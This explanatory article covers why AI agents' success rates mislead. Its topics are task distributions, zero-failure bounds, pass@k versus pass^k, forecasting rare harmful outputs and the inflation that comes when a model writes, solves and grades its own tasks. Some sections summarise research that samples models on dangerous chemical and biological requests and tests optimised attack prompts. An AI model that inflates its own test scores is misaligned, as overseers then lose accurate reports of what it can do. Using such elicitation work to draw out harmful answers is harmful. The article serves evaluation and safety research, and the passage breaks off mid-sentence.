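# Why a perfect success rate can hide brittleness: testing AI agents beyond easy and self-generated tasks

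## What does an agent's success rate measure?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in several steps by calling tools such as a browser, a file system or a code interpreter. Agents repair software, answer customers' questions, look things up and fill in forms. Developers usually test an agent by giving it a set of tasks and checking each result. The agent's success rate is the share of attempted tasks that it passes, and it is the standard figure for comparing agents.

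People mostly want to use an agent's success rate to predict how often it will fail on the work they are about to give it. The rate can predict this only if the test tasks resemble that work. An agent can pass every test task and still fail on unusual inputs, broken tools or requirements the test left out. The risk is greatest when the agent wrote the test tasks itself, because it tends to write tasks it can already do.

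### The parts of a test

*Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of results from thirty agent benchmarks, defines a task as an instruction paired with an initial state of the environment, meaning whatever system the agent acts on. For an agent that handles returns for an online shop, the environment is the shop's database and payment service. One task might pair the instruction to refund order 4417 with a database in which that order exists, the customer paid by card and the parcel arrived last week. *OmniStepBench* (2026) includes more in the task, such as the available tools and a time limit. This wider definition is useful because under it, a refund with a working payment service and the same refund with one that keeps timing out count as two different tasks.

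An agent's success rate measures the combined performance of a language model and its scaffold, the code that turns the model's text into actions and feeds the outcomes back to it. Krsteski and colleagues treat model and scaffold as a pair because the same model can get substantially different results with a different scaffold.

A success rate also depends on the checker, the procedure that decides whether a task was done. It may be a script, a comparison of end states, a person or another language model acting as judge. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the record of what an agent wrote and did from the outcome. An agent may tell the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A checker that reads only the closing message will count some failures as successes. Checkers can also count successes as failures.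 In an example from the same guide, the model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen, but failed the task as written.

Many tasks have several checks, and someone has to decide how to combine them. If the refund task has five checks and the agent passes four, it fails under a rule that requires every check to pass but succeeds under a rule that requires 80%. The checks also cover only the requirements that somebody thought of. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), a course outline for software testers, distinguishes verification, which checks whether a system meets its specified requirements, from validation, which checks whether it meets users' needs where they use it. If the shop forgot to check that returned shirts go back into stock, an agent that never restocks them can still pass every check.

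### The score as a weighted average

A routine task is common and well specified, and all its tools work as expected. An example is refunding a customer who bought one shirt by card and returns it before the deadline. An edge case is a legitimate but unusual input, state or combination of requirements. For example, the customer may have paid half the price with a gift card that has since expired, or may be returning two items from an order that the shop has already partly refunded. These requests are legitimate because the shop owes the customers a correct answer, and a competent clerk would find one.

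Definitions of "edge case" vary. BSI's *Edge case* (2022), an entry in a British standards vocabulary, limits the term to a single rare but plausible value and calls a combination of such values a corner case. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, an essay on self-driving cars, also includes new combinations of ordinary things, such as a road worker holding a stop sign on a pole. The broader definition suits agents better because many of the shop's awkward returns combine familiar facts. Koopman adds that although each edge case is rare, there are so many that they are common in total. For example, eighty different oddities, each appearing in one return out of a thousand, make up 8% of all returns.

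An agent has some success rate on each kind of task, and its overall score is the average of those rates, weighted by how much of the test each kind takes up:

score = sum over kinds of task of (share of that kind in the test) × (success rate on that kind)

The shares add up to 1 and form the test's task distribution, which is how often each kind of task appears in the test. Real use also has a task distribution, and putting its shares into the same formula gives the success rate that users will experience. A kind of task with a share of zero doesn't affect the result, however badly the agent does on it.

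The idea comes from software engineering, where the distribution of tasks in use is called the operational profile and the checker is called the oracle. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo et al., 2025) applies it to language models, starting from the observation that the same software can be reliable for one group of users and unreliable for another. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos et al., 2026) uses the same weighted sum for systems of several agents, but with failures instead of successes.

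Now some invented numbers, which will serve as the running example. The returns agent always succeeds on routine tasks and succeeds on 25% of edge cases. Edge cases are 8% of real use. When the agent writes its own test tasks, they are 0.1%. In use, its success rate is

0.92 × 100% + 0.08 × 25% = 94%

and on its own tasks it is

0.999 × 100% + 0.001 × 25% = 99.925%, or about 99.9%.

Other mixtures give other scores:

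| Task distribution | Share of edge cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Edge cases only | 100% | 25% |
| Half and half | 50% | 62.5% |
| Real use | 8% | 94% |
| The agent's own tasks | 0.1% | 99.9% |

All the figures in the table are correct and describe the same agent. The success rates in the last two rows differ by only about six percentage points, but the failure rates differ by a factor of eighty, with six failed returns in a hundred in one row and fewer than one in a thousand in the other.

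The self-written test is also almost useless for detecting improvement. If the developers raised the agent's success rate on edge cases from 25% to 75%, the overall rate for users would rise from 94% to 98%, but the score on the agent's own tasks would rise by only 0.05 percentage points. An agent that failed every edge case would still score 99.9% on its own tasks. A test of a hundred of those tasks would most likely contain no edge cases, and the agent would then get a perfect score.

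If an agent never fails on routine tasks, the inflation in its score is the share of edge cases in real use minus their share in the test, multiplied by the agent's failure rate on them. Here that is (0.08 − 0.001) × 0.75, or about 0.059. The inflation disappears if the agent handles edge cases as reliably as routine ones. An agent with a perfect score on an unrepresentative test may therefore be excellent, but the score alone can't show whether it is.

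The weights also guard against concluding that an agent fails often just because a tester has found a hundred ways to break it. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives the arithmetic for ordinary software: removing a hundred faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

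The formula works best if the tasks within a kind are about equally hard, which is how Tunctürk and colleagues choose their categories. If the few edge cases that the agent writes are easier than its customers' edge cases, its success rate on them will be above 25% and the score will rise a little further. The formula also counts all failures alike, so a refund that is five euros short counts as much as a deleted order database. For claims about real use, Zhao recommends reporting the severity of failures alongside their frequency.

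### One model in several roles

A test requires someone to write the tasks, solve them and judge the results. Different people do these jobs in a public examination, but when agents are tested, one model can do two or all three. A self-generated task is one that the agent, or the same model, wrote or chose before being tested on it.

If the agent also writes the tasks, it controls the shares in the formula. In the running example, this lowers the share of edge cases from 8% to 0.1%, with no change in what the agent can do. Whoever writes a task usually also sets the expected answer. If the agent wrongly treats shipping costs as refundable, it will write a task whose "correct" refund includes shipping, repeat the error when solving it, and pass.

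If the solver judges its own results, the measured success rates change but the shares do not. The misreading that led the model to a wrong refund can also lead it to approve that refund. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), a catalogue of such problems, uses "circularity" for a related and wider pattern in which a system under test absorbs the judge's signals. It predicts that the system's scores will rise without any gain in real use. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) uses the word for the simpler case in which one model both produces and scores a text. One protection is to use held-out cases, which are test cases that the agent could not see while it worked.

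The problem is milder when one model writes and judges the tasks and an unrelated model solves them. The first model's errors still count as correct, but the solver is less likely to share them, so they will lower the solver's score more often than they raise it.

When one model writes the tasks, attempts them and judges the attempts, both parts of the formula can drift upwards together. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes a system that can run this way. OpenAI's GPT-4o invents tasks, attempts them and judges the attempts that a program cannot check. While writing a task, it also tests how easily the solver completes it and adjusts the difficulty. This arrangement is reasonable for mapping what a model can and cannot do, which was the system's purpose, but the overall share of solved tasks would poorly predict the model's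 success in use. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (2026), a system that generates test questions, instead assigns its crucial roles to different families of models.

The extra score that a model gets on a test it wrote, labelled or judged itself is called self-bias.

### Brittle, inconsistent or unable

An agent is brittle if it does well on routine tasks but fails when conditions change in ways it should be able to handle. Suppose the shop's database starts to list the delivery date before the order date. An agent that used to handle ten out of ten returns correctly now reads the wrong column and gets all ten wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same example, a database that returns its columns differently, to illustrate "practical brittleness".

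An agent is inconsistent if its results vary even when the task stays the same. For example, it might receive the identical return ten times, refund it correctly seven times and get it wrong three times. This is common because language models produce their output partly at random. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate over repeated trials, so seven successes out of ten give 0.16. An agent that always fails the task scores the maximum of 1, the same as an agent that always passes, because both are perfectly repeatable.

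An agent can also lack the ability to do a task under any conditions. For example, if customers send in photographs of handwritten receipts and the model cannot read handwriting, it fails every time, however neat the writing is. Anthropic notes that with strong models, a success rate of zero over many trials usually points to a broken task, so it is worth rechecking the task before concluding that the agent lacks the ability.

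These weaknesses can occur together, and a single success rate does not separate them. In the running example, "succeeds on 25% of edge cases" could describe an agent that reliably solves a fixed quarter of them and none of the rest, or an agent with a one-in-four chance on each. Both score 94% in use. Running every edge case three times distinguishes them, because the first agent passes all three trials on 25% of the edge cases, while the second does so on 0.25³, or less than 2%. Anthropic calls this measure pass^k, for k trials, and contrasts it with pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k trials. Here pass@3 would be 25% for the first agent and 58% for the second, so a team that reports only pass@3 would prefer the second.

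### Three remedies

The developers of the returns agent don't know how often it succeeds on edge cases or how common edge cases are in real use.

Evaluators can build an adversarial task suite, a set of tasks chosen or altered because the agent is likely to fail on them. They can also use fault injection, deliberately making a tool or the environment misbehave during a task, to see whether the agent recovers and reaches the correct end state. The fault can be loud (an explicit error) or quiet (a plausible but wrong result). They can also draw tasks from sources other than the agent, such as records of real requests, so that the agent no longer chooses what is tested.

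Searching for failures and injecting faults mostly measure success rates under difficult conditions, while records of use show how often those conditions occur. Zhao distinguishes debug testing, which looks for failures to fix, from acceptance testing, which assesses whether the evidence supports a claim about intended use, but their results can be combined. A suite of only edge cases would give the developers the 25% success rate, and a log of real returns would give them the 8% share of edge cases. With the agent's success rate on routine tasks, the formula then gives an overall rate of 94%. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes that benchmarks publish scores reweighted this way, by the mix of tasks in deployment, wherever that mix is known.

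## How much does a test without a single failure prove?

Suppose the returns agent has passed all 200 tasks in a test. Its measured failure rate is zero, but an agent that occasionally fails could have got the same result by luck. The perfect score does make a high failure rate implausible, and a short calculation shows how high the true rate could plausibly be.

### The zero-failure bound

Call the true failure rate p, and assume that the tasks are independent, so that the result on one task has no bearing on the others. The agent passes one task with probability 1 − p, two tasks with probability (1 − p)², and n tasks with probability

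chance of no failure = (1 − p)^n

An agent that fails 1% of tasks passes 200 in a row 13% of the time. At a failure rate of 5%, the chance drops to about 4 in 100,000. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would make a perfect score less than 5% likely. The highest value that survives satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so

95% upper bound on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n. This shortcut is known as the rule of three.

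| Tasks passed without a failure | Exact bound on the failure rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 200 | 1.49% | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |

Nobody knows who first used the rule. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, cites a 1975 letter by Rümke on what it means to report that "no side effects were observed", and a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, presented the rule to surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations without complications. They applied it to published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bound on that risk ranged from 0.4% for the largest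 series to 12% for the smallest.

Eypasch and colleagues point out that a high bound from a small series doesn't mean the operation is more dangerous. Likewise, there is less evidence about an agent that has passed 20 tasks than about one that has passed 3,000, but that doesn't mean it is worse.

The "95%" means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a perfect score would turn up less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound. That claim needs a prior, a judgement made before the test of how plausible each failure rate is. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, compared the two approaches on the shutdown software of a nuclear reactor. For 99% confidence that the software would fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000, the bound requires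 4,603 failure-free demands, and a prior that treats all failure rates as equally plausible requires 4,602.

Littlewood and Wright doubt that even 99% confidence in a low failure rate is what a user needs, because it doesn't give the probability that the system will work for the next year without failing. Under the same uniform prior, an agent that has passed all n of its test tasks has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) of passing the next m. After its 200 successes, the returns agent has about a 50% chance of passing another 200 tasks of the same kind without a failure, and a 9% chance of passing another 2,000.

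*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting advice, and that using a cautious upper bound in later decisions can backfire. For example, suppose agent A has passed all of its 50 tasks and agent B has failed 4 of 200. A team that uses A's upper bound of 6% as its failure rate will choose B, which failed 2% of its tasks. Yet under a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally plausible beforehand, the expected failure rate is 1.9% for A and 2.5% for B. The article recommends basing the prior on real knowledge. If earlier versions of the agent failed one task in twenty, 50 clean results justify less optimism than the uniform prior suggests.

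Littlewood and Wright show that when an agent fails a task and the developers fix the fault, repeating the same test with fresh tasks can be too lenient, because an early failure is evidence that the system was built poorly. If the reactor software fails on its 1,000th demand, their rule requires the repaired version to handle 5,635 further demands without a failure, which is more than the original 4,602. If the failure comes on the last demand of the first test, 2,033 more are enough. Without such a rule, developers can pass by repeating the test until the agent succeeds. An agent that fails 1% of tasks will get a perfect score on 200 tasks after seven or eight attempts on average, even if nobody improves it.

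Many evaluations report a score with a standard error instead of a bound. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) noted that question-and-answer tests of language models mostly lacked error bars, and showed how to compute them from the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent measurements follow a bell curve. For a success rate s on n tasks, the standard error is the square root of s(1 − s)/n. A perfect score therefore has a standard error of zero, whether the test had 20 tasks or 3,000. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) objects to this method for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, and recommends the Wilson score interval or a simple Bayesian interval. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 98.1% to 100% for 200 successes out of 200, and from 83.9% to 100% for 20 out of 20. These limits are slightly more cautious than the rule of three because the Wilson interval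 allows for errors in both directions.

### More tasks of the wrong kind

In the running example, the agent wrote the 200 tasks itself. It fails 0.075% of such tasks, so its chance of a perfect score is 0.99925^200, about 86%. The bound of 1.5% is correct for tasks the agent writes, but the agent fails 6% of real returns, four times the bound. If the developers had picked the 200 tasks at random from real returns, the agent would have failed about twelve, and its chance of a perfect score would have been 0.94^200, about 4 in a million.

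A longer test of the same kind wouldn't fix this. Among 3,000 self-written tasks there would be about three edge cases, and the agent would probably fail at least one. If it failed perhaps two, the developers would estimate a failure rate of 0.07%. As they added tasks, their estimate would approach 0.075%, but the figure they need is 6%.

The reactor's owner avoided this problem by using a simulator. Everyone involved accepted that the simulated emergencies had the same statistical make-up as those the software would face in operation. Without that match, Littlewood and Wright's 4,603 demands would have shown little.

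Developers without such a simulator can still correct the bound if they know the mix of tasks in real use. Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992), in *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, derived formulas that combine clean test results with the distribution of inputs, so that testers can adjust the estimate when their view of that distribution changes. A cruder calculation than theirs is enough for the returns agent. There is an 82% chance that its 200 tasks include no edge case at all. In that case the perfect score limits the failure rate on routine tasks to 1.5% and puts no limit on edge cases, where the agent might fail every time. With the shares from real use, the bound becomes

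0.92 × 1.5% + 0.08 × 100% = 9.4%

which is above the true rate of 6%, as it should be. Another 2,800 routine tasks would bring it down only to 8.1%, and no number of them could bring it below 8%. Five edge cases would be far more useful. The agent has about one chance in a thousand of passing five in a row, so the developers would almost certainly discover that something was wrong.

### Near-duplicates and repeated runs

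The formula (1 − p)^n also assumes that the tasks are independent. Littlewood and Wright call this an idealisation, but defend it for the reactor on the grounds that real emergencies are far apart in time. It is harder to defend for an agent's test tasks. Suppose the agent writes 20 return scenarios and makes ten versions of each by changing the customer's name and the order number. If it can handle one version, it can almost certainly handle the other nine. The 200 successes then provide little more evidence than 20 would, and the bound is close to 14% instead of 1.5%.

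Between these extremes, statisticians use an effective sample size, the number of independent tasks that would carry the same information. With m versions of each scenario,

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between results within a scenario. It is 0 if the versions are independent and 1 if they always pass or fail together. At ρ = 0.5, the 200 tasks count as about 36, for a bound of roughly 8%. Unfortunately, a perfect score gives no way to estimate ρ, because all the results are the same. The evaluators have to take it from an earlier test that included failures, or play safe and count scenarios instead of tasks. Statistical software can adjust standard errors for such clusters, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* finds that the adjusted intervals are also unreliable on small tests.

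Running the same 20 tasks ten times each also produces 200 results. These show how consistently the agent handles those 20 tasks, but little about how it would handle others. If the agent does the same thing every time it is given a particular task, nine of the ten runs of that task add no information.

Repeating a task does show how far users can rely on the agent for that particular task. The zero-failure bound applies here too. Three successes in three runs are consistent with a failure rate as high as 63% on that task, and ten in ten with a rate as high as 26%. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each of 20 tasks will still pass all of them in a single run 12% of the time.

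For a task with success rate s per run, pass@k (at least one success in k runs) and pass^k (success in all k) are easy to compute:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k

pass^k = s^k

For a task with a 90% chance per run, they quickly diverge:

| Runs (k) | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 72.9% |
| 5 | 99.999% | 59.0% |
| 10 | over 99.999% | 34.9% |

The right choice between pass@k and pass^k depends on whether somebody can pick out the good attempt. A programmer who has reliable tests can ask for five versions of a function and keep one that works, so pass@5 fairly describes what the agent offers. A shop can't do the same with refunds, because it can't issue several to one customer and then choose among them. If ten customers make the same request, all ten refunds must be correct, and the probability of that, pass^10, is about one in three.

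Evaluators can estimate pass^k by calculating what share of the possible sets of k runs contain only successes. If nine of ten runs succeed, there are 120 ways to choose three runs, and 84 of them contain only successes, so the estimate for pass^3 is 70%. This is better than cubing the 90% success rate, which gives 72.9%. Cubing overestimates slightly on average, because lucky results raise the cubed figure more than unlucky results lower it. For a whole test, evaluators should estimate pass^k for each task and then average the results, because cubing the overall success rate gives the wrong answer if some tasks are harder than others.

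### Rare failures at the scale of deployment

A failure too rare to show up in a test can still happen many times in use. If the returns agent deletes a customer's account once in 10,000 returns, a test of 200 real returns will miss the problem 98% of the time. A shop that handles a million returns will lose about a hundred accounts. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) expect that behaviour developers never observed will become prominent after release, purely because people use language models so much.

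Longer tests soon become impractical. By the rule of three, a bound of 1 in 100,000 on the failure rate takes 300,000 tasks without a failure, and a bound of 1 in a billion takes three billion. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats plain sampling as infeasible across this whole range. Testers can instead search for failures on purpose, but this doesn't show how often failures will happen. They can also extrapolate from near misses.

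*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a language model's answers vary. A harmful request that the model refuses once has some small probability of getting a harmful answer on another try, which the paper calls the request's elicitation probability. Evaluators can estimate it by sampling many answers or, for one fixed answer, compute it directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word. A test of 1,000 requests without a single harmful answer therefore still yields 1,000 probabilities, and the highest show how close the model came to failing.

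To make the forecast, Jones and colleagues first convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They plot each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. Then they fit a straight line and extend it to find the score that only one request in 100,000 will reach. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts this straight line for a broad class of distributions.

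An example with invented numbers shows what a straight line means on this scale. Suppose a test produces no harmful answers, but the riskiest of 100 requests has a 1 in 10^8 chance of producing one, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent has halved, and along the line it halves again with every tenfold increase in requests. The riskiest of 10,000 requests would therefore have a 1 in 100 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 a 1 in 10 chance.

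To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, and gave them to several of Anthropic's Claude models. They used 100 to 1,000 of the requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about fifty, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also gave false reassurance more often, underestimating the risk 72% of the time, against 34% for the straight line.

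Most of these results concern the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but differs from the probability of a useful harmful answer. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword. When no request in the small set had a probability above 50% but one in the larger set did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. They also found that the combined risk can be high even when no single request is very risky, because many small probabilities add up.

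For an agent, the score would be the chance of failure on each task, which evaluators would have to estimate from many runs that may each take minutes. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, describe a method that needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They deliberately make an unsafe version of the model, sample from it, and weight each answer to account for how much less likely the original model is to give it. The method requires access to the model's internals, and they tried it only on single answers, not on agents.

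Angell and colleagues also show how much one run per request can miss. They put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Its most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but after 10,000 tries at each, 74.0% had produced at least one harmful answer. Innocent rewording could shift a request's risk by several orders of magnitude. They also used 30% of a set of reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and did so accurately. This was a much easier test than the one Jones and colleagues set themselves, because the unseen set was only a little more than twice as large as the set used for prediction, and a random split leaves versions of the same request in both sets.

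Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, gave the straight-line forecast a harder test, using real user messages that had been flagged as toxic. They predicted the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. They trace such errors to the assumptions that the highest scores keep following a straight line far beyond the test set, and that the test set includes the kinds of input that will cause the worst failures in use. Jones and colleagues had made the second assumption openly, since they drew their small and large sets from the same source and left changes in the mix of requests for later work. But Schwarzer and Niekum point out that a test set from the same source can still miss those inputs. In one of their experiments, 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks.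 A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one.

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to retrain the model so that its worst failures follow the same trend as its near misses. In their two main experiments, which used a small language model and a simple grid game, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. They don't expect a better forecasting method to be enough by itself, because a model's results on common inputs sometimes reveal almost nothing about how it will do on rare ones. The returns agent's own 200 tasks have this problem. They usually contain no edge case, so even a line that fit their ten highest scores perfectly would forecast only how the agent will do on routine returns.

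## Why are the tasks an agent sets itself often easy for it?

In the running example, the returns agent includes almost no edge cases when it writes its own test. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, saw something similar in a real agent. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, tools for reading, writing and listing files, and a file of notes that carried over between runs. When the user gave it no task, the agent had to propose one and carry it out. Over several runs it wrote a temperature converter, a calculator, a program that makes up passwords, and checkers for palindromes, leap years and prime numbers. It also wrote several programs that recognise perfect or square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues report that it solved its own tasks "very well".

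The same agent did worse on tasks from people, failing in ways that a tester who looked only at its self-chosen tasks would have missed. It followed long, detailed instructions reliably, even across several files, but it failed when a request was ambiguous. Sometimes it gave up too early, and sometimes it didn't explore its files enough to work out what the user meant. It could answer questions about "the agent" in the source code, but not the same questions about itself.

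The study is qualitative, gives no success rates, and covers one model that was small even in 2025. Newer work suggests that much larger models also keep to a narrow range when they write tasks without examples. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2 each write 1,000 requests this way. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a set contains. DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0, GPT-5.5 scored 11.1, and the other two scored lower, while a pool of only 175 human-written instructions scored 20.0. The experiment didn't test whether the models could carry out their own requests.

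That matters because a narrow range doesn't inflate a score by itself. In terms of the earlier formula,

inflation = sum over kinds of task of (share in the agent's own test − share in use) × (success rate on that kind)

The score rises only if the agent sets itself too many of the kinds of task it handles best. If it set itself far too many calculator tasks but was no better at them than at anything else, the sum would be zero. Four mechanisms make an agent likely to over-produce the tasks it handles best.

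### Familiar tasks and blind spots

A language model writes by repeatedly picking a likely next word. When someone asks it for a programming exercise, it therefore tends to produce one that appears often in its training data, such as the leap-year checker found in many tutorials. Those tutorials also contain the solution, so the more common a task is in the training data, the more likely the model is both to propose it and to solve it. Nachkov and colleagues attribute the calculators and converters to the training data, and add that the model had probably never been trained to invent tasks.

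Telling a model to be original does little to make its tasks more varied. Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026), who train agents to call tools in *Tool-R0*, warn that a generator told only in general terms to be diverse settles on a few likely patterns. They instead pick the subject area, the number of tools and the number of calls at random and write them into each prompt. In *Gym-Anything* (2026), which turns ordinary software into environments for agents, Gemini 3 Pro also often produced near-identical instructions. *Gym-Anything* therefore shows the model every earlier task before it writes the next, and deletes tasks that are still too similar.

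A model also can't write a test for a problem it has no information about. If the returns agent lacks the information that gift cards expire, it will never generate a return with an expired card, and it will mishandle the first one that a customer brings. Vague requests are also easier when the agent writes them itself. When a customer writes "please sort out my last order", the agent has to find out what the customer means, but when it sets itself the same task, it can choose any meaning.

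This may be enough to explain why agents seem to avoid what they can't do. In a position paper, Yu and colleagues argue that models favour "structurally clean and familiar tasks" and neglect rare but demanding ones, such as those that depend on a subtle metaphor, but they did not measure this tendency. To show that a model avoids tasks because it is bad at them, researchers would have to find kinds of task that it can describe but fails at, then check whether it proposes them less often than their frequency in its training data would predict.

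### One misunderstanding in three places

Misunderstandings like the earlier one about shipping costs affect the task, the answer key and the solution. Calculating the key with a reliable outside program removes only some of these errors. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to turn planning problems into mathematics. In one role, the model writes a story, a mathematical version of it and some code. A standard optimisation program solves the mathematical version, and the result becomes the answer key. In its other role, the model sees only the story and has to reach the same result.

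The optimisation program ensures that the calculation is correct, but it doesn't check whether the mathematics matches the story. Suppose the story says that a firm must keep at least one of two warehouses open, and the model reads this as exactly one. It writes the wrong constraint, and the program returns the correct answer to the wrong problem. The model then repeats the misreading as solver and gets full marks. To keep the mathematics consistent with the story, Jiang and colleagues rely on the instructions to the story-writer and on the solver's separate attempt at the problem. That attempt catches only the misreadings that the two roles don't share.

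In one example, the untrained model misread a diet problem from an outside benchmark. It treated each food as either included or left out, although the diet could contain several portions of it. No diet of single portions met the nutritional targets, so the model's program crashed. With smaller targets, the same misreading could have produced a plausible answer, and only a check against an independent answer key would have revealed the error.

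Many pipelines check the answer key by having the solver attempt the task several times. *Skill Self-Play* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps a task only if the most common answer matches the key, and Acikgoz and colleagues have a similar rule. This removes keys that are wrong by accident, but not those that are wrong because of a misunderstanding the solver shares. Worse for a tester, it also removes tasks with correct keys if the solver keeps giving the same wrong answer, and those tasks would have revealed a stable weakness.

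### Failed tasks disappear

Developers have good reason to discard tasks that nobody has completed, because some are impossible. For example, a generated task may ask for a refund on an order that doesn't exist. The simplest way to prove that a task is possible is to complete it, and in an automated pipeline the agent usually has to do this itself. In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), the task-writing model explores an environment, proposes a task and carries it out, and the system saves the final state as the answer key. *Daedalus* (Edy, Conti and colleagues, 2026) also requires the model that proposes a task to complete it first.

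A small calculation shows what this does to a score. Suppose an agent writes 100 tasks and has a 90% chance of completing each of the first 50 but only a 10% chance on each of the others. Its average success rate is 50%. If the developers keep only the tasks that it completes on one trial run, about 45 of the easy tasks and 5 of the hard ones remain. On a fresh attempt at those 50 tasks, the agent's expected success rate is

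0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%

In general, the requirement raises the average success rate by the variance of the success rates divided by their mean, which here is 0.16/0.5, or 32 percentage points. In the running example, it would remove three quarters of the few edge cases that the returns agent writes, so about one in 4,000 tasks would be an edge case.

The effect is weaker if a stronger model does the trial run. Edy and colleagues use GPT-5.4 to propose and complete tasks, then have the smaller GPT-5.4-mini attempt them. The tasks can therefore include some that GPT-5.4-mini always fails, but none that GPT-5.4 failed to complete.

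### Asking for hard tasks

Telling an agent to write hard tasks works only if the agent can judge what is hard. Tabib and Deedar (2025), in *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, tested this with GPT-4o, now an old model. Starting from 21 hard problems on the programming site LeetCode, they had it write 385 new hard problems with large inputs and tight limits. They then removed any remarks about difficulty and asked the same model to rate each problem easy, medium or hard. It rated 384 medium and one hard. It also rated 385 real problems that LeetCode classes as hard, calling 321 easy, 43 medium and 21 hard.

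Nobody tried to solve the new problems, so the experiment shows that GPT-4o's labels were inconsistent but not that its problems were easy. The ratings of the real problems are also weaker evidence against GPT-4o than they look, because Tabib and Deedar had removed or paraphrased numerical details such as the maximum input size. A conventional classifier that had those numbers, and relied on them heavily, labelled 86% of problems correctly, against 38% for GPT-4o. Still, a developer learns little from a "hard" label assigned by the model that wrote the problems.

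Newer models also misjudge difficulty, making some tasks too easy and others too hard. In the system by Edy and colleagues, GPT-5.4 aims for tasks that are challenging but solvable. It revises a task as too easy if GPT-5.4-mini completes it three times in a row with no earlier failures, and as too hard after eight failures. Over 90 sessions in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, GPT-5.4 made 183 revisions. Guidelines drawn from earlier revisions reduced the number to 161, and a survey of the apps before the first session reduced it further to 118. These totals include both kinds of revision.

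In Jiang and colleagues' results, the problems that missed the intended difficulty were mostly too hard. They gave the solver eight attempts at every problem whose mathematics was valid. It never solved 55.7% of them, solved 32.3% one to six times, and solved 12.0% seven or eight times. Their training rewards the story-writer for problems with many interlocking constraints, which may explain why so many were too hard. Some of the unsolved problems may also be faulty, with a story that doesn't fit its mathematics. Either way, a model that writes its own tasks doesn't have to write easy ones if its developers train it to write hard ones.

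### Rewarding a proposer for the solver's failures

Self-play training is the best counterexample to the idea that self-generated tasks are easy, because it systematically pushes toward harder ones. A proposer writes tasks and a solver attempts them. The two may be separate models or one model in two roles. Training rewards the solver for correct answers and the proposer for tasks that the solver sometimes fails.

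The reason for "sometimes" lies in how the solver learns. In GRPO, a widely used training method, the solver attempts a task several times, and training strengthens the attempts that scored above the group's average. If all the attempts pass or all of them fail, there is nothing to compare. For a task with success rate p, the variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p). This is zero when p is 0 or 1, and largest when p is one half. Liu and colleagues derive the chance that a group of G attempts teaches the solver nothing:

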